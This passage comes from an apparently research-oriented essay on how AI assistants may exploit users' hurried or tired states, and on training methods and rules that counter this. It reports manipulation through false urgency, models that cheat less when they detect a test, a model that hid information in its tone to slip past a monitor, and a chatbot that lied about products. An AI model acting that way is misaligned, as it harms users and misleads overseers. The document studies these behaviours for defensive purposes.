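|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 23% | 6% | 17 points |
| Hurried, if the push acts outside deliberation | 35% | 10% | 25 points |
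| Hurried, if β scales the push too | 30% | 12% | 18 points |

The simplest comparison is between calm and hurried people who see the large Renew button. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 23% to 35% at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 223 people in each group. The number comes from

n = (1.96 × √(2 × m × (1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p) + q × (1 − q)))² / (q − p)²,

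where p is 0.23, q is 0.35 and m is their average. Because n depends on the square of the difference, detecting a rise half as large would take roughly four times as many people.

Carelessness alone could cause such a rise, so the design includes the reversed push proposed earlier. The researchers have to check whether the button makes more difference to hurried people than to calm ones, which statisticians call an *interaction*. This means comparing two differences, each with its own random error, so detecting a 12-point interaction takes around 450 people in each of the four groups, about twice as many as detecting a single difference of that size.

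In the table, the predicted interaction is smaller, about 8 points, if the push acts outside deliberation, and almost zero if β scales the push. Detecting 8 points would take about 700 people per group, or 2,800 in total. Renewals are so rare in two of the groups that they vary less there, which reduces the number of people needed. A study of this size is expensive, though Akbulut and colleagues recruited more than 10,000 people. A study as small as Sabour and colleagues' could miss the effect.

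If money is limited, inducing a stronger state in the volunteers would help more than recruiting a few extra ones. A state that lowered β to 0.25 would produce an interaction of about 19 points, which a study with 150 people per group could detect. But the researchers would then learn about severe states, and an assistant may succeed in steering users by producing mild states in a great many people.

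### Checking the state and asking again the next day

The clock might raise renewals for some reason other than hurry, such as annoying people or making the assistant seem efficient. The researchers therefore need to measure the volunteers' states, and no single measure is enough.

Response times are easy to record and, as the drift-diffusion model suggests, can help distinguish hurry from fatigue. Volunteers can rate how tense or worked up they feel. Afterwards, the researchers can ask them to recall the options, including the price of the cheaper plan. Someone who renewed without noticing that price probably didn't compare the plans carefully, although a volunteer who can't recall it may have weighed it and then forgotten it.

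If volunteers rate their tension before choosing, the question may calm them down or alert them to what is going on. If they rate it afterwards, the choice can influence their answer, which was a weakness of the ratings in De Freitas and colleagues' farewell experiment. One solution is to ask a random half of the volunteers before the choice and the rest after it.

A follow-up the next day can show whether people stand by what they chose. They may defend the choice out of pride if only asked for their opinion, so it would be better to let them choose again for money, without a clock or a large button. If the plan's cash value changed overnight, or people learned something new about it, a reversal wouldn't show that they had decided badly the first time.

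The researchers should count reversals as a share of everyone in the group, not just of those who renewed. Suppose that, as in Dana's case, 88% of the people who renewed would let the plan lapse on reflection, whether they were hurried or calm. Comparing only those who renewed would make the clock look harmless, even though reversed renewals rise from 20% of the whole calm group to 31% of the whole hurried group. The researchers also have to report how many people didn't return, since those who felt tricked may be the least likely to come back.

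### Limits on upsetting volunteers

Researchers can hurry people for ten minutes without much risk, but they can't ethically frighten them about losing their real family photos. Akbulut and colleagues argue that causing real harm in such studies isn't defensible. They asked participants about invented investment funds, food supplements and charities, and an ethics board chaired by independent academics oversaw the work. At the end, participants watched a video explaining the deception and had to pass a quiz on it.

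Sabour and colleagues used hypothetical dilemmas and excluded people who reported mental or physical health conditions. These precautions are sensible but make the results less informative about the users who most need protection. Someone with an anxiety disorder might react far more strongly to a countdown than anyone in the study did. Finding that mild hurry has little effect on healthy volunteers would not show that an assistant is safe for everyone.

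Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using states that occur naturally. They could randomly assign volunteers to take part in the morning or late in the evening, then give everyone the same request. This would show how ordinary tiredness affects choices. The results would apply directly to state exploitation, but to state shaping only if the assistant can make people about as tired as a normal day does.

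### Assistants that suspect a test

An assistant may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic looked for signs of such recognition in the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its audit conversations, the company's reviewing system linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this doesn't tell us how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Monitoring a model's actions and reasoning may not reveal this either. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models indicate that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

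Two sets of experiments measured the effect of telling a model about a test, and their results seem to conflict. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. These results come from one task, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

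Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling an agent it was being evaluated produced no significant change. But telling it what the evaluation was for made it do much better or worse at the safety task, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. This may be compatible with peralice's result, because peralice's line also hinted at the purpose by mentioning behaviour.

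Hsu and Arnesen also compared six models' decisions in safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Suspicion therefore doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. An assistant might press Dana harder than it would a real customer if it thinks it's being tested on salesmanship, or not press her at all if it thinks it's being tested on honesty. Testers could tell different copies of the assistant that the test has different purposes and see how much the rate of countdowns changes. If it changes a lot, the test provides little evidence about normal use.

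Matched versions help somewhat, because both copies are probably equally likely to treat a conversation as a test. If doing so halves the number of countdowns each one uses, the difference between them shrinks but doesn't disappear. But an assistant that never uses countdowns when it treats a conversation as a test will show no difference and pass.

Replaying real conversations would give the assistant fewer signs that it is being tested. A tester could take a customer's real chat, stop it just before one of the assistant's messages and let the assistant continue. This works well for testing a single message, but the recorded customer can't respond to it. To see how a tactic unfolds over ten turns, the tester would again need a simulated user, which the assistant might recognize as a test.

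An operator could avoid giving the assistant a test to detect by building the comparison into its product, where the rules would be real. For a random half of customers, a renewal would take effect only if they confirmed it the next morning. For the rest, the first answer would be final. The operator would tell the assistant which rule applied to each customer. If the assistant hurried people more often when their first answer was final, the operator would have evidence from ordinary use that the hurrying depends on reward.

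## Training methods and written rules that counter it

An operator that finds its assistant hurrying customers can tell it to stop, but that doesn't change the reward that trained it to hurry them. Researchers have proposed several ways to change the reward or the feedback behind it. The assistant's message affects the user's state, which affects the user's choice and then the reward, and each method interrupts this sequence at a different point. Most of these researchers were addressing slower or more lasting problems, and their methods have different weaknesses when applied to a fright that lasts only ten minutes.

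### Scoring a message as if the user had stayed calm

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what it ought to be like and easy to do harm by influencing it on purpose. People's political beliefs are one of their examples, and Dana's state of mind would qualify too. They don't try to write a reward for good states of mind. Instead, they score an action by the reward it would have earned if the delicate part had developed as it would have after some default action. The score of an action a is

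U(a, Z_default),

where U is the reward and Z_default is the delicate state that would have followed the default action. An assistant trained on this score gains nothing by changing Dana's state, so it has no instrumental control incentive on it.

Suppose the default is a plain request with the large Renew button. Adding a countdown that alarms Dana raises her renewal rate from 23% to 57%. The path-specific score, however, is the rate at which she would renew if she got the countdown but stayed as calm as the plain request would have left her. That rate is 23%, so the countdown adds nothing to the score. The button still adds its 11 percentage points, because it works without changing her state.

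Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. Someone is blocking the short path beside a river. The long path earns 1 point and the short path 10, so an ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent trained on the path-specific score takes the long path. But if the person has already fallen in by accident, it takes the short path, which the researchers consider the right behaviour in many cases. The equivalent for an assistant is state exploitation. An assistant trained this way would not exhaust Dana, but it would still gain from asking her at twenty to midnight, when her tax return has already exhausted her.

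The designer also has to choose a way to estimate how Dana would have felt anyway. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three options: simulating what would happen under a default policy one trusts, applying a rule for how the state usually changes, or freezing the state at its current value. They consider the first the most principled, but at nine in the evening, a good simulation would predict that Dana will be tired by midnight whatever the assistant does, so the assistant would gain by waiting. If her state were frozen, the assistant would plan as if she will stay as alert as she is at nine, so it would have no reason to wait. This cruder method therefore protects her better, unless she is already exhausted when she opens a chat.

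A mistaken baseline doesn't restore the assistant's incentive to alarm her, as long as the assistant's actions don't affect the estimate. The estimate is hard to make, though. An A/B test measures only the countdown's total effect, because everyone who sees the countdown is also exposed to the alarm. An operator could get closer with the experiment proposed earlier, in which the clock is for an unrelated errand. Farquhar and colleagues add that psychological states are hard to observe, and that experiments alone can't identify these effects over more than one step.

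They also tested the method on a simulated recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, but they still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift. There was no meaningful loss of accuracy, and training took at most 15% longer. The method only stops a system from using people's states as a means, so a tax assistant trained this way could still exhaust Dana as badly as before.

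### Charging for the change

Another approach leaves a system able to gain by changing users' preferences, but penalizes it for doing so. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues trained a model on records of what users had been shown and what they chose, to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences before it was deployed. They then trained recommenders on the sum of three scores: engagement, how much users would have valued the same items with the preferences they started with, and how much they would have valued them with the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

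In simulation, the added terms reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 but raised the sum of the three scores from 6.33 to 16.05. The result was similar when the recommender trained on the learned model of users instead of the simulated users. Carroll and colleagues built the simulation so that the recommender gained by moving people towards preferences that made their choices *less* random. A system can therefore benefit from a higher β as well as a lower one, and these terms discourage large changes in preferences either way.

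In Dana's case, these terms would detect nothing because her preferences stay the same. An operator could instead deduct points when a message lowers her β below a baseline. The alarming message gains 0.34 renewals and lowers β by 0.75, so a penalty above about 0.46 points per unit of β would outweigh the gain.

A mistaken baseline does matter here. Suppose the charge is 0.5 points per unit, and the operator wrongly believes that Dana's β would have fallen to 0.5 by evening anyway. The assistant is then charged only for the fall from 0.5 to 0.25, so it loses 0.125 points and gains 0.34. To deter the message, the operator would need a charge of almost 1.4 points per unit. An operator that earns money from renewals would have a motive to assume its customers are tired.

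A baseline can also be too calm. If the company will delete Dana's photos, an assistant penalised for any alarm it causes would score better by not telling her. Carroll and colleagues recognise a similar problem, and say they don't want a system that actively tries to keep preferences static. For a true warning, a fairer baseline is how worried Dana would be after reading the contract herself. The operator could estimate this by showing some customers only the contract terms and measuring their decisions, then penalise the assistant only for alarm beyond that level.

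### Shortening the horizon

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) targets plans that take several steps by training a system only on the reward for its current step. To keep the system from becoming short-sighted, an overseer judges in advance how useful the step will be later, and this approval counts as part of the reward. The overseer must not base the approval on what happens afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the system then has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not later states or rewards.

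One of their experiments resembles softening up a customer before asking for something. A Gemini model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had set up the task so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrite. In one example, it described the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost none. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

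The protection disappeared when the approval depended on results. In one variant, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the outcome as the approval for the first step. The trained model learned to sway the frozen copy with its tone. Similarly, if the operator approves of forty tedious questions because customers who answer them tend to renew, the assistant will learn to ask them. MONA would remove the assistant's reason to ask them only if the overseer judged the questions by whether they were likely to help Dana.

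MONA doesn't prevent an assistant from alarming a user and making a request in the same message, because this needs no later step. Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't fix one-step problems, such as an assistant telling people what they want to hear. They advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. An operator could treat every sentence as a step, so that a warning about lost photos no longer earned credit for the renewal that followed. But the assistant could put the warning and the request in one sentence, such as "Renew now or lose your photos". MONA is therefore better suited to preventing gradual fatigue than sudden alarm.

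The method also keeps a system from learning a good plan if the overseer fails to see its value. In a toy environment, longer horizons tended to improve performance but made cheating more likely. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, for which they preferred better monitoring. They developed it for future systems whose plans people can't follow.

### Asking for the verdict later

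If Dana rates the assistant while she is still relieved about her photos, her relief affects her rating as well as her choice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) collect feedback after the consequences are visible. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so a language model simulates them. In their main setting, a chatbot advises a shopper who wants, for example, a television with 8K resolution. The shopper decides, learns whether the purchase met the requirement, and only then rates the advice.

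When the researchers trained chatbots on immediate ratings, simulated shoppers became more satisfied while the real value of their purchases fell. One chatbot learned to say that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. The researchers then tried two versions of the chatbot on 200 people:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after deciding (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
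| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted it | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the two chatbots apart until they saw the results. This is strong evidence that people can miss bad advice when they rate it immediately, although the shoppers had been misinformed rather than made less deliberate.

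When a user's state is temporary, the delay matters more than the information. The storage plan works as advertised, so Dana would learn nothing new from a simulated outcome, and she would still be flustered when she saw it. She needs a night's sleep. The assistant must also lose a point for each renewal that she would undo the next day. If it only earned a point for each renewal that she would make again, it would still gain by sending the alarming message. The message raises such renewals from about 3% to 7%, because Dana occasionally repeats the mistake even when rested.

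The next table compares this objective with the earlier ones, assuming that Dana would rather let the plan lapse, that everyone gives a verdict, and that the baseline is correct. The penalty is 0.5 points per unit of β.

| What the assistant scores | Plain request, Dana rested | Message that alarms and asks | Plain request, Dana already tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Renewals, path-specific | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
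| Renewals, minus a charge for lowering β | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Renewals she would repeat, minus those she would undo | −0.18 | −0.44 | −0.44 |

Only the last objective discourages state exploitation as well as state shaping. It also gives the assistant a reason to leave reluctant customers alone, since not asking scores zero. Asking a customer who wants the plan would score 0.72 if she is rested and 0.60 if she is tired, so the assistant would again do better to ask when she is rested.

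However, the operator has to get an answer from most of its customers. If it counts those who don't answer as satisfied, alarming Dana becomes the better strategy again once fewer than 57% respond. Few people complain without being asked. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations with Claude and found signs that a user had acted against their own values in only 0.018% of them. They consider this a lower bound, because someone who regrets following the assistant's guidance may never return to say so.

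The assistant could also influence Dana's later verdict, for example by telling her in the morning that her photos are safe thanks to her quick decision. Farquhar and colleagues criticise *RLHS* on similar grounds, arguing that feedback that depends on outcomes rewards a system for arranging those outcomes. *RLHS* anticipates this objection and answers that its simulated outcomes can come from a model that never sees the conversation, so the assistant can't distort them. That defence doesn't cover a real person's verdict the next day. The best compromise may depend on how long the influence lasts. Dana will have recovered from a fright by morning, but if she has come to rely on the assistant for every decision, her later verdict will be no more independent than her first.

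### Giving suspect judgements less weight

Horter and colleagues keep the immediate judgements but give some of them less weight. Their method, described earlier, assigns a choice a lower β the higher a language model rates the likelihood that a known bias influenced it. When β is small, a surprising choice has little effect on the reward model's estimate of what the person wants.

The researchers tested this on two sets of questions about cognitive biases, marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. On the larger set, a Mistral model answered 42.4% of the questions correctly before this training. After training with β fixed at 1, it had learned the bias and answered only 1.8% correctly. With the adjusted β, it answered 67.6% correctly. Its score on a separate test of truthfulness barely changed. On the smaller set, the method also beat every fixed β, but that comparison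 used only 21 test questions.

The improvement depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 biases that it recognised more than 85% of the time, the method gained over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. Dana's renewal contains no textbook error for such a judge to find, so an operator could instead let β depend on the hour or the length of the session. But then a tired person who decides well would lose their full influence. To avoid this, Horter and colleagues judge each answer and not just the situation, so that someone who avoids the trap keeps their full influence.

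This method corrects errors in the data, so it helps an assistant learn what people want. It doesn't by itself remove a deployed assistant's incentive to make users less deliberate. If Dana's assistant earns a commission on sales, it still earns one after learning her preferences more accurately, and the better model may even help it identify reluctant customers who are more likely to buy when flustered.

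If the operator kept retraining the assistant on its users' ratings, reweighting could also give it a new incentive to upset users before disappointing them, because a flustered user's complaint would count for less. The operator could avoid this by giving complaints full weight whatever the user's state, or by asking the user again later.

### Rewarding people's ability to choose

An objective can also reward what people are able to do. Heitzig and Potham's version favours a higher β, as shown earlier, but they present only theory and leave experiments to a companion paper. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested a different version with language models. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, they trained programming assistants to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

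The Empower method starts with finished programs. It picks a point in a program and uses a language model to estimate how likely each possible continuation is, given the text so far. It then trains the assistant on the longest stretch of the actual program whose total probability stays above a threshold. The assistant stops when the next lines become hard to guess and leaves them to the person.

In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would enjoy using this assistant more than an untrained one limited to short suggestions. This assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained one. People accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained one's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. All the tasks were competitive programming problems, and the programs used for training came from another language model.

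With this method, the assistant learns from finished text and never from how users react to it, so it can't raise its training score by changing a user's state of mind. The method's designers don't emphasise this advantage.

An assistant that stops only where people become unpredictable can still make important decisions for them. The agent described earlier asks Dana for 40 approvals a day, of which she would give 39. The version of Empower in the user study accepted any continuation whose probability was at least one in sixteen, or about 6%. If each approval has a 39 in 40 chance, the probability of 40 in a row is 36%, so an agent that followed this rule would approve everything for her, including the one request she should refuse.

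The definition of empowerment also needs care. Ellis and colleagues build on *effective empowerment*, which measures how much a person's actions reveal about what happens next. If Dana's choice alone decides whether the plan renews, her effective empowerment equals the unpredictability of that choice. Without a push, she renews 12% of the time when rested, which gives 0.53 bits, and 38% of the time when tired, which gives 0.96 bits. An assistant that directly maximised effective empowerment for a single choice would therefore gain by tiring her. Tiring her lowers Heitzig and Potham's measure by one bit, because that measure depends on whether she gets what she is aiming for.

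Such an objective may also harm other people. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants in simple grid worlds to maximise one person's effective empowerment while a bystander pursued their own goals. The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions. In one of their everyday examples, an assistant keeps a manager's options open by reserving all the meeting rooms. If Dana shares her storage account with her brother, an assistant that protects only her choices could leave him with fewer. Heitzig and Potham try to prevent this by adding up everyone's power, giving the most weight to those who have the least.

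### When slowing someone down becomes paternalism

Objectives that favour clear thinking can lead an assistant to delay people who want to get on with things. Whether a delay is worth it depends mostly on the stakes. If one option is worth 2 units more to Dana than the other, and sleep restores her β from 0.25 to 1, waiting until morning gains her about 0.52 units on average. If the difference is only 0.2 units, she gains less than 0.01. The benefit falls about seventyfold when the stakes fall tenfold, because even a rested person makes many mistakes when the options are close. Suggesting that a user sleep on the decision may therefore help with a mortgage but would be a nuisance with a pizza order.

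Delay also has drawbacks that β doesn't capture. The plan may expire overnight, or Dana may want to stop thinking about it. She knows these things better than the assistant does, which is a good reason to offer a delay and let her decline it. Refusing to act until morning would be more intrusive. It would be worse still to treat her clear answer as a symptom of tiredness and act on a guess about what she really wants. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that their method risks paternalism when a language model reinterprets what people say. They defend it by saying that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has shown people to be less rational. That defence doesn't cover an assistant's guess about someone's mood, for which the evidence is much weaker.

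A person can avoid most of this problem by making the rule in advance. If Dana asks her assistant on Monday not to discuss purchases after ten in the evening, it is following her judgement when it declines to discuss one on Wednesday night. She should still be able to change the rule, perhaps with the change taking effect the next day.

An operator could also steer users by selectively delaying them. Its assistant could tell a customer to sleep on it when she wants to cancel, but let her renew immediately. This would resemble the laborious cancellation procedures that companies already use. A tester can check for it by giving the assistant two equally tired customers, one leaning towards cancelling and the other towards renewing, and seeing whether it slows them equally.

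### What developers' written rules cover

Developers also write down how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* says that the assistant must not steer users to pursue its own agenda, whether by manipulating them psychologically or by concealing relevant facts. A section added in October 2025 discourages behaviour that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

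Anthropic's constitution (2026) has rules closer to Dana's case. It lists false urgency, exploiting emotions and threats as ways of manipulating users against their interests, and doesn't let operators turn the model against them. It allows appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant, which permits a true warning about the photos. Its criterion for reliance on the model is whether the person would endorse that reliance on reflection.

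The constitution also suggests that something has probably gone wrong if the model would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. This test covers state exploitation, even when the request is innocently worded. For example, an assistant would be uncomfortable telling Dana that it waited until she had finished her tax return because she agrees to more when she is tired. But the test works only if the model knows how it is influencing the user, and an assistant that learned in training to ask forty questions before a renewal might sincerely describe them as thorough.

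A published rule has no effect unless training makes the model follow it. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared ways of doing this with older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. This suggests that developers should teach a model why it is wrong to fluster people, not just show it examples of countdowns to avoid.

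It is less certain how far models apply such lessons beyond the cases they were trained on. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote for the company's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model that has learned not to invent deadlines might still learn to wear people out. Later training on user feedback could also undo the lesson, as it undid the original safety training in Williams and colleagues' experiments. Comparing the matched versions described earlier would be a good way to find out.

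### Measures that make users stop and think

A product can also slow people down without any change to the model. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to do this in *To Trust or to Think*, with 199 participants making decisions with an AI's help. One design showed the AI's recommendation only on request, another asked people to make their own decision first, and the third made them wait for the recommendation. Compared with simply showing a recommendation and an explanation, these designs made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong.

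People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most. An assistant trained on user ratings would therefore learn to drop those designs, and a company that compared versions by customer satisfaction would probably drop them too. The designs also helped people with a high need for cognition more than others. Shaw and Nave found that these people were less prone to cognitive surrender, so the benefit seems to go mainly to those who need it less.

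Asking for Dana's own answer first would protect her only if the assistant asked before she became tired or alarmed. If it first asked at midnight, both her answers would come from the same state. The assistant could instead ask on Monday what she wants to do, then show her that answer beside any later request. She could still change her mind, but she would have to notice that she was doing so. If the price had gone up or she had found a use for the plan, the assistant could list those changes.

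Break reminders address fatigue more than alarm, and they interrupt people who are happily absorbed in something useful. The screen-time tool in Allcott and colleagues' experiment avoided some of this problem because users chose their own limits. An assistant could similarly let users set the hours in which it may ask them to buy something, and an amount above which it pauses before any payment. The operator would lose some renewals, mostly from people who would have regretted them.
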